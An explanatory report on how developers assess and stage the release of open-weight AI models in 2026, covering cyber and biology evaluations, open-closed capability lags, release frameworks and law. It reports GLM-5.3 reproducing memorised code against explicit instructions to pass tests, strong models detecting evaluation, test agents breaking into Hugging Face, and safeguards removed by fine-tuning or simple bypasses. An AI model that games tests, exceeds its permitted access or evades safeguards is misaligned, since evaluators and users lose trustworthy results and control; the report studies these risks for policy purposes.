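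Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and at least one left little room to distinguish between strong models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on the test of practical knowledge, the best open and closed models all scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A small difference on such a test is weak evidence of how the models would differ in a laboratory.

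### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

In July 2026 another American developer, Thinking Machines, reported a similar exercise for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither was among the world's most capable models, so the company mainly wanted to know whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether features such as Inkling's handling of images and sound might make a harmful ability easier to use, even if the ability was not new.

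The company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on hacking. The altered models provided no new uplift and were comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was "not likely to add material risk".

This was a narrower test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, while OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at dangerous tasks. The difference may not matter much, because most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology model came from removing refusals and from the web browser. Thinking Machines' post gives no scores, so readers can't see how close the models were to their rivals or how large a gap the company would have considered material.

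Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI, which developed the Safety Gap Toolkit, looked at weapons and hacking. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research tested for sabotage and deception by the model. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models. Where safeguards were relevant, none found them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models. The company conducted the fine-tuning study itself.

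### Who checks the developer?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each chose the comparison, decided how much added risk was acceptable and applied that standard to a model they wanted to publish. In OpenAI's case, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the company used a moving target and its own internal framework, without external oversight. SecureBio's involvement only partly answers this, because outsiders helped measure the model but could not have stopped its release.

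Still, both companies did far more than most. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that developers designed existing tests largely for closed models, so the tests miss risks particular to open ones. They propose four evaluation approaches proportionate to those risks. Only one of the 37 families satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

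The most important change is to test the model an attacker would have, which may be quite different from the one they downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning.

The level of ability that triggers concern should also be set more cautiously for open-weight models than for closed ones, as Tse and colleagues recommend. They argue that a dangerous ability is more likely to lead to misuse in an open-weight model because the developer can't add controls later. (Z.ai helped write this framework. Government testers found that the safeguards on its own model, GLM-5.2, allow help with developing cyberattacks.) Tse and colleagues do add a point in favour of the very largest models, which are so hard to run and fine-tune that misuse is likely to be concentrated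 among well-resourced groups.

Once a model's weights are released, outsiders can use them to check the developer's claims. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, some major developers impose legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith tests of their safeguards.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between the best open and closed models is one measure of how much capability closed release still keeps from attackers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at around three months.

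Two government bodies have concentrated on cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covered both general ability and cyberattacks in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that CAISI had earlier tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

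| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
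| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

(CAISI did not state the lags for GLM-5.2 in months. They are the time between its release and that of the closed models it matched, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.)

AISI's range combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the range implies, since it did not get as far in that attack as a second-tier closed model released seven months before it.

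It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models had been catching up on cyberattacks. But *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) includes a CAISI chart in which the general gap widens over time. The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be the better guide to new tasks.

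Open models improved again with Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. On a test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times on average.

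The institutes inferred that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

### A baseline that keeps rising

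How much misuse a release adds depends on which models are already available. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its test of long cyberattacks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of the scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open model, has since done so too. An open model with that ability would have added a great deal of misuse in December 2025, but a second one released after Kimi K3 would add very little, even though it would be just as dangerous in itself.

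A developer can therefore pass a marginal-risk test by waiting. If a model is too far ahead of existing open models to pass today, rivals will probably release something similar within months, and releasing the model will then appear to add no risk.

The lag between closed and open models has some value if defenders use it. AISI describes it as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI also cautions that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

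An open model that matches an older closed one can also make an ability much cheaper to use. In AISI's network attack, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, a difference that scores alone don't show.

### A laboratory trial with novices

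All these tests measure models, and it is uncertain how much a capable model helps a person do harm. The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only.

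Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course in using AI models, but no instruction in the laboratory methods. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

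Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI access cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly any participants finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The null result is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

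Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The team pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

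The models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

The trial has limited bearing on today's open models. Participants used hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, which is roughly equivalent to using an open model that doesn't refuse requests. But the strongest open models are now more capable than those systems. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, nearly four months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

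The comparison with the internet also only partly shows how much misuse open release adds. An attacker who can't download a new model can still use older open models and any hosted models that will help, so releasing the new model should add less misuse than having AI at all. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. A criminal would have to arrange all of this, and AI might help more or less with that than with the laboratory work.

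### Documented harm

Fake sexual images of real people are the clearest case of harm done with open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents from 2023 in which people used open image models to make them. These incidents also come close to showing that releasing the weights added harm, because people had trained models to depict particular victims, and providers of hosted image models could block that use. Some offenders would no doubt have used Photoshop instead, but that takes more skill.

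There is some evidence of other harmful uses. One example is a surveillance system in Mali, which a subscriber designed with Claude and which now runs on local models. Others are the fraud and malware projects that 10a Labs found. This section's evidence on biological weapons and major cyberattacks comes from tests and a trial, and includes no known victims.

This record is hard to interpret because misuse of a downloaded model leaves no logs for a provider to search. A fake image eventually reaches a platform or a victim who can report it, but the victim of a well-written fraud may never learn that a model wrote the message, let alone which one. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models do little harm, and it is no evidence about models much stronger than the ones people used a year or two ago.

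### Small additions can compound

Even if every release adds only a little risk, the total can become large. Suppose each release raises a risk by a fraction $g$ of its current level. After $n$ releases, a risk that started at $R_0$ is:

$$R_n = R_0 (1 + g)^n$$

With $g = 0.05$ and $n = 10$, ten developers could each correctly report a 5% increase in risk while the total risk rises by about 63% ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$). To address this problem, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging the absolute danger of an open model as well as its marginal risk, so that a series of releases can't reach a high level of danger through small increases alone.

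The calculation assumes that every release extends what attackers can do, but often a release doesn't, because an attacker needs only the best available model for the task. If ten developers publish models of about the same ability, the first may raise the risk by 5% and the other nine by almost nothing. It also assumes that defences stay the same, though banks, software companies and governments may improve theirs. So the 63% figure illustrates how marginal assessments can miss a trend, but it isn't a forecast.

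A developer could compare its model with the best existing open model and also with the open models available on a fixed past date, such as January 2025. The second comparison would show how much the whole series of releases since then had added to misuse, even if the new model added little by itself.

The usual reply is that one developer can't stop the series of releases, because if it withholds a model and a competitor publishes a similar one, attackers lose very little and the cautious developer loses users. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American policy group that opposes such restrictions, asks whether limiting access to one provider controls the capability itself or only determines who can use it easily and who must look elsewhere.

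This reply works well for a mid-ranking model such as Inkling, because people could already download models that were at least as strong in dangerous subjects. It works less well for a model that would become the strongest available, because its release would raise the baseline for everyone else. Even then, withholding the weights may have only a brief effect. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model at cyberattacks when Z.ai released it in June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 about six weeks later.

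Any developer can give the same reply, though, and if they all do, the risk keeps rising in small steps that none of them feels responsible for. A common review of the leading open models could at least track the total risk. The United States has a voluntary safety review for AI models, but MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August, in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that it apparently excludes open-weight models.

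## How do developers choose between open, staged and restricted release?

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much added misuse is acceptable. Several release decisions from 2026 are documented well enough to compare, and two older ones still influence the debate.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and withheld the largest version. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It published a small version at once and larger ones in May and August, while outside partners studied misuse and detection. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed in November, when OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although one group of partners had found that extremists could fine-tune the model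 to produce propaganda.

The delay gave researchers time to work, but it is hard to tell whether it prevented any harm. Two computer science graduates had already rebuilt the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing and published their copy in August. GPT-2 was also too weak for most of the harms people now fear, so its uneventful release is poor evidence about stronger models.

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers whose applications it approved. The licence ruled out commercial use. Meta said it restricted access partly to prevent misuse. This kind of release limits access only while every recipient keeps the files private, and within about a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not recover them all. In July, it published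 the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

### Mythos, Astra and GLM-5.3

By 2026 developers were restricting some models mainly because they were so good at finding software flaws. In April Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare their defences. Thinking Machines compares this to responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair. Anthropic took the same approach in June, offering the public Fable 5 but not Mythos 5.

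OpenAI sold its model more widely but restricted some of its capabilities. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber danger, the highest on its own scale (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow. According to OpenAI's launch post, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported at the time that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and OpenAI plans to widen that group.

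Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, then other customers got hosted access. The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) on the German site KIberblick. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously justified a delay publicly on safety grounds.

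| Model | Who got access first | What the public got | What the developer can still tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | A small group of trusted organisations | Nothing at first; in June, Fable 5 with strong safeguards | Everything |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Selected security partners | Hosted access, then the complete weights | Its own hosted service and, in law, the licence |
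| GPT-6 Astra (September) | A limited set of organisations; a small group of testers for the full cyber functions | A hosted version that refuses advanced cyber requests | Everything |

Z.ai adopted a term from restricted release, "trusted access", for a programme that reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Such a programme makes sense for a hosted model, but once the weights were public, unverified users could download the same model and bypass the programme. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

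Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise, so it should have expected the model's cyber ability to improve, but the size of the improvement seems to have surprised the company. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the ability as "emergent" and faster to develop than expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the model's skill at turning flaws into attacks grew more than Z.ai had planned. On ExploitBench, which tests that skill, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double the 24.4% of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

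### What can a two-week delay achieve?

Two weeks is long enough to run the standard tests several times, train the model to refuse more requests, and let partners look for flaws in important software before attackers have the model. Z.ai also searched for flaws with its own models. On the day of the announcement, it opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws they had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, as eWeek reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

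Repairing flaws takes much longer than finding them. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai was still withholding the details of 2,383 of those flaws, 98% of the total, on 18 August, ten days before the weights came out. Google's Project Zero, a well-known team that looks for software flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to produce a repair. Many of the flaws were therefore probably still open when the public got GLM-5.3, which may be able to find them again for anyone who downloads it.

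The added refusals did not last either. The security company Irregular tested the officially released weights, without fine-tuning them, on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Anthropic also tested the model and found that fairly simple techniques got around its safeguards, as Reuters reports in *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

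A delay for testing is most useful when a bad result could stop the release. When Z.ai announced the delay of GLM-5.3, before the tests were finished, it also gave an approximate release date, and it kept to that date. It may have been ready to postpone again, but it published no standard that the model had to meet. The model card lists scores on 16 benchmarks but no results from the two weeks of safety work.

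Security partners did examine the model before the release, so outsiders were involved, but their findings are not public. The independent results arrived afterwards:

- Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.
- The US standards institute, NIST, called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.
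- Press accounts of Irregular's tests appeared in October, about two months after publication.

These results differ on how close GLM-5.3 is to the best closed models. Anthropic's figures put it nearly level with Mythos, but in simulated attacks OpenAI's Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios and GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13. Reuters cautions that the two sets of scenarios were not identical. All three testers reported too late to change the release.

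The two-week delay was short compared with the natural lag between closed and open models. Just before GLM-5.3 appeared, AISI had put that lag at four to seven months for cyber skills, so the delay lengthened defenders' head start by roughly a tenth. That still helps an organisation that would otherwise have had no warning, and it was a small burden on Z.ai. The delay is best seen as a courtesy to defenders, since outsiders have almost no evidence with which to check it as a safety test of the weights.

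### The Concordia AI and Z.AI procedure

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI published a more formal framework for deciding how to release a model. It adapts an earlier framework, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, that sets "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", or early warnings. Much of the earlier framework depends on the developer being able to check users' identities, filter requests or withdraw the model. The new one deals with what is left when the developer can't do these things.

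The developer first assesses what the model could do after a capable attacker has modified it. The developer simulates such an attack, including fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights, and gives auditors full access to the model's internals. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user, from ordinary people who run what others have made to well-resourced groups with expertise, data and computing comparable to the developer's. Open release gives all of them the weights, so the assessment has to cover the most that any of them could do with the model.

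Next, the developer sets a lower threshold of dangerous ability than it would for a hosted model. Tse and colleagues give no formula, but a simple one shows the reasoning. Let $c$ be an attacker's chance of success with the model's help, $b$ the share of attempts that a provider's safeguards stop, and $k$ the factor by which open release multiplies the number of attempts. An open model then does the same expected harm as a hosted one if:

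$$c_{\text{open}} = \frac{(1-b)\,c_{\text{hosted}}}{k}$$

Suppose a developer's hosted safeguards stop 90% of misuse attempts, and the developer tolerates a 20% chance of success for an attempt that gets past them. If it expects open release to double the number of attempts, the matching threshold for open weights is 1%. If the safeguards stop only half of the attempts, the threshold is 5%. (These figures are invented.) How much stricter the standard for open weights should be depends on how well the hosted safeguards work, which varies a great deal between, say, biology and fraud.

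The threshold depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how resilient society is. The first three determine how much danger a release creates. Resilience covers things like computer security and checks on orders for genetic material. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model could be too risky this year and acceptable later. The developer also compares the model with existing tools and with the best closed models, and examines it more thoroughly the closer it comes to them.

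Finally, the developer sorts the model into a zone:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has maliciously fine-tuned | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of what happens afterwards |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and by hosting platforms | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or offer hosted access while the decision about the weights is open |
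| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

If a developer learns that a model belongs in the red zone after publishing its weights, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures outside the model, such as stronger defences. They also ask developers to repeat the tests whenever a model changes significantly, and to check periodically whether many small releases have together changed the overall danger.

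### Which zone does GLM-5.3 belong in?

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. They write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is Z.AI's announcement of 14 August, which cannot show what happened in the following two weeks. Z.AI also co-wrote the framework, so the model is worth checking against the procedure using the public evidence.

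| Question | Public evidence on GLM-5.3 | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| What could an attacker make of it? | The released version refused none of Irregular's tasks. Nobody has published a test of a version fine-tuned for attacks. | How much further training would add |
| How close is it to the best closed models? | On Z.ai's own figures, slightly ahead at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% for Fable 5), well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%) | Which skill matters more |
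| What does it add to existing open models? | On the same exploitation test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% | How large an increase is material |
| Who can run it? | It has 753 billion parameters. KIberblick puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes, but others can host it. | Whether the likely attackers can afford this |
| Can society absorb it? | Thousands of flaws under embargo shortly before release; defenders can use the model too | How quickly people will install repairs |

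Finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers, while building working attacks mostly helps attackers. Someone who gives more weight to finding flaws would rank GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models, and for models at that level the framework calls for standardised tests and shared safety guidance. Someone who focuses on exploitation would rank it lower and ask for less than those measures.

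GLM-5.3, however, would probably fail the marginal-risk test that Thinking Machines applied to Inkling, because Irregular, NIST and Z.ai itself all found that GLM-5.3 had stronger cyber skills than its open predecessors.

The exploitation scores also matter for judging the release of GLM-5.2, because every gain in GLM-5.3 came from further training of the same base model, whose weights Z.ai had published in June under a permissive licence. The framework requires a developer to assess what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights through further training. By that standard, the risk of releasing GLM-5.2 already included GLM-5.3's abilities, although an attacker would have needed training methods and computing power similar to Z.ai's to reach them. A developer that applied the rule strictly would have to predict what its own research would achieve over the next year before publishing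 any weights.

The capability scores may also partly reflect what the model memorised in training. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 open-source code with planted flaws and found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that has memorised the original code can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. CyberGym, the flaw-finding test, uses known flaws, so memorisation may have raised that score too, though nobody has shown this. It may also have raised the closed models' scores, since Irregular saw the same behaviour in them.

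On this evidence GLM-5.3 looks like a yellow-zone model. Its abilities were new among open models, its refusals did not hold even without fine-tuning, and many flaws had yet to be repaired. Green requires that even a maliciously altered version be broadly acceptable, and no public result supports that. The yellow zone does allow staged access followed by open weights, which could be offered in defence of the release. But something has to change during one stage before the next begins, and no such change was documented in those two weeks.

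The framework does not settle this dispute, because it sets no numerical threshold for how much ability crosses a yellow line in an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set such thresholds. The framework is more useful for the questions it requires a developer to answer. If a developer published its answers, outsiders would at least know which judgement to dispute.

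### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines proposes a simpler rule in which developers choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step and use what they learn from each release to plan the next. A developer might first offer a hosted model to a limited group, then open it to the public with monitoring, and eventually release the weights. Before the weights are released, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. Monitored public use comes before full release so that the developer can see how people misuse the model in time to respond.

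These stages do not have to end in open weights. Before each one, the company wants evidence about the model, including what it can do without its refusals, and about whether the organisations that must defend themselves have had time to prepare. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe to publish as defences improve.

Hosted fine-tuning is an important part of this plan. Thinking Machines argues that it gives users most of the benefit of open weights while the provider keeps control, but accepts that it allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access. The company has a commercial interest in the proposal because it sells such a service, called Tinker. That is no reason to reject the idea, but the earlier evidence on hosted fine-tuning suggests that the benefit depends on how strictly the provider screens its customers' data.

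The Thinking Machines rule differs from the zones mainly in that it starts from restricted access, whereas a developer using the zones classifies the danger first and then chooses a suitable form of release. The rule requires evidence before access is opened up, so a lack of evidence counts against release. This suits a decision that nobody can reverse. Under the rule, Z.ai would have needed findings from the security partners that justified moving GLM-5.3 from hosted access to open weights, and it has published no such findings.

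But the phrase "the evidence supports" leaves at least as much to judgement as the colours do. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each step, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt progress or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It has promised a fuller framework with stop conditions. Until that is published, two developers could follow the rule in good faith and make opposite decisions about the same model.

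### Revenue, reputation and rivals

A developer that keeps its weights private can charge for every use, so restricting release is often both the cautious choice and the one that brings in more income. Z.ai also earns money from subscriptions and hosted access, but anyone with enough hardware can compete with it once the weights are out. The licence for GLM-5.3 is stricter than its predecessor's. Companies that host the model for others must pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a set amount, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*. The requirement could discourage careless hosting and also gives Z.ai some power over its largest competitors, but it has no effect on an attacker with a private copy.

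Restriction can be expensive too. In late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei described the delays as costly and said that no particular danger had prompted them. The company had gone public on 19 November. Its valuation reached $2 trillion that day and had since fallen to about $1.3 trillion. Anthropic was delaying products just as it acquired shareholders who would want them. It can afford this better than most developers, and its existing models stayed on sale.

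Delaying a release for safety makes a developer look responsible, but it also advertises the model, since only a powerful one needs holding back. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking this kind of publicity with GPT-2. KrASIA describes GLM-5.3's security skills as a new selling point for Z.ai, and the announcement of the delay came with scores that placed the model above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws. A delay can be useful whatever the motive, but the desire for publicity helps explain why a company might prefer a short, well-publicised delay to a long one.

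Competition probably limits how long developers delay a release more than anything else does. GLM-5.3 was level with Kimi K3 on one general index, and Kimi K3 was already available, so customers had an alternative if Z.ai waited for months. Developers of closed models also respond to rivals, at least in public statements. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. He may be right, but OpenAI sells the competing product, and its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

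National rivalry adds to commercial rivalry. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States will cede this field to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. An American developer can cite this argument as a reason to publish, much as a Chinese developer can cite American competition. The argument has some force, because developers elsewhere will build on the best model they can download, with whatever safeguards it has. But Hedlin recommends safer models, which a contest to publish first is unlikely to produce.

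### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A model is exempt if its weights are public and its licence lets people use, change and share it freely, but its developer must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. An open-weight model whose licence sets commercial conditions may not qualify for the exemption.

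The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which broadly means that it is capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Its developer must then test it, including by trying to attack it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate of training computation is:

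$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. GLM-5.3 has about 40 billion active parameters, so by this estimate a model of its design would cross the threshold only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token can therefore become very capable while staying near or below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, which covers such models if officials notice them in time.

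Someone who alters a published model can become legally responsible for it if the change significantly affects its abilities or its systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough threshold of more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Removing refusals for a few dollars uses far less than that. Tse and colleagues regard responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled, and the European rules do little to settle it for cheap ones.

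The United States relies on voluntary measures. In September, Anthropic and other leading companies signed an agreement with President Trump that commits them to police themselves. The US safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, as MacCarthy pointed out in August. Officials have considered going further with open models. The Manhattan Institute has instead proposed a "safe harbour" for open weights, which would legally protect developers who meet certain conditions.

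Export controls work only before a model's weights are published. A government can forbid a company to send weights abroad, but it cannot order people in other countries to delete them, and tracing private copies would be hopeless. American export rules generally exclude information that its owner has published. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published ones, but the government withdrew it within months. The controls China proposed in October 2026 could block future downloads of its best models but would not affect copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

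In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against focusing only on the first aim, since the Chinese government insists on both even where they conflict. In September a national standards committee, TC260, issued version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their own security duties, and specify prohibited uses. Following these recommendations would better inform responsible users, but a list of prohibited uses won't deter someone who intends to attack a network.

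### Should governments require tests before release?

In his November essay, Amodei repeated his July call for mandatory testing, run by government agencies or other outside organisations. The best argument for this is the timing of the GLM-5.3 findings. Outsiders found within weeks that the model's safeguards were weak and its attack skills unusually strong, but by then no one could act on it. The same tests in August might have changed the release decision, or at least told defenders what to expect. Testing also costs much less than training a leading model.

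A common requirement would help cautious developers as well. A company that spends three months on tests now loses customers to one that spends two weeks. If every company had to produce the same evidence, cautious ones would be at less of a disadvantage, and developers could no longer set the standard, run the tests and judge the results themselves.

The main difficulty with testing laws is that they bind only developers in the countries that pass them, while people everywhere can download models from countries that have not. American testing rules might have delayed GLM-5.3 if an American company had developed it, but its developer is Chinese. If the rules led American companies to publish less, users would turn to models that nobody had been required to test. An agreement between the United States and China would largely remove this problem, since most of the leading open models come from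 those two countries, but neither currently requires such tests.

Opponents also doubt the tests. Models can reproduce memorised answers, and Tse and colleagues note that the strongest models increasingly detect when they are being tested. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after Irregular had expressly forbidden it. A useful law would also have to require tests of altered models, which take more time and skill. Small developers would struggle to pay for these tests, although a threshold based on capability could exempt most of them.

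Requiring approval for every powerful model would give an agency the power to refuse release. The US government used such a power against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. An agency could block a model for political or commercial reasons, or take too long to decide. David Sacks has accused closed laboratories of wanting the state to remove their open competitors, and his accusation would be harder to dismiss if those laboratories helped to write the tests.

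Much of this last objection applies to approval rather than testing. A government could leave the release decision to developers but require them to have outsiders test an altered version of each highly capable model, and to publish a summary of the results before releasing the weights. Developers could still make bad decisions, but this rule would have required Z.ai to show by 28 August what its two weeks of testing had found.
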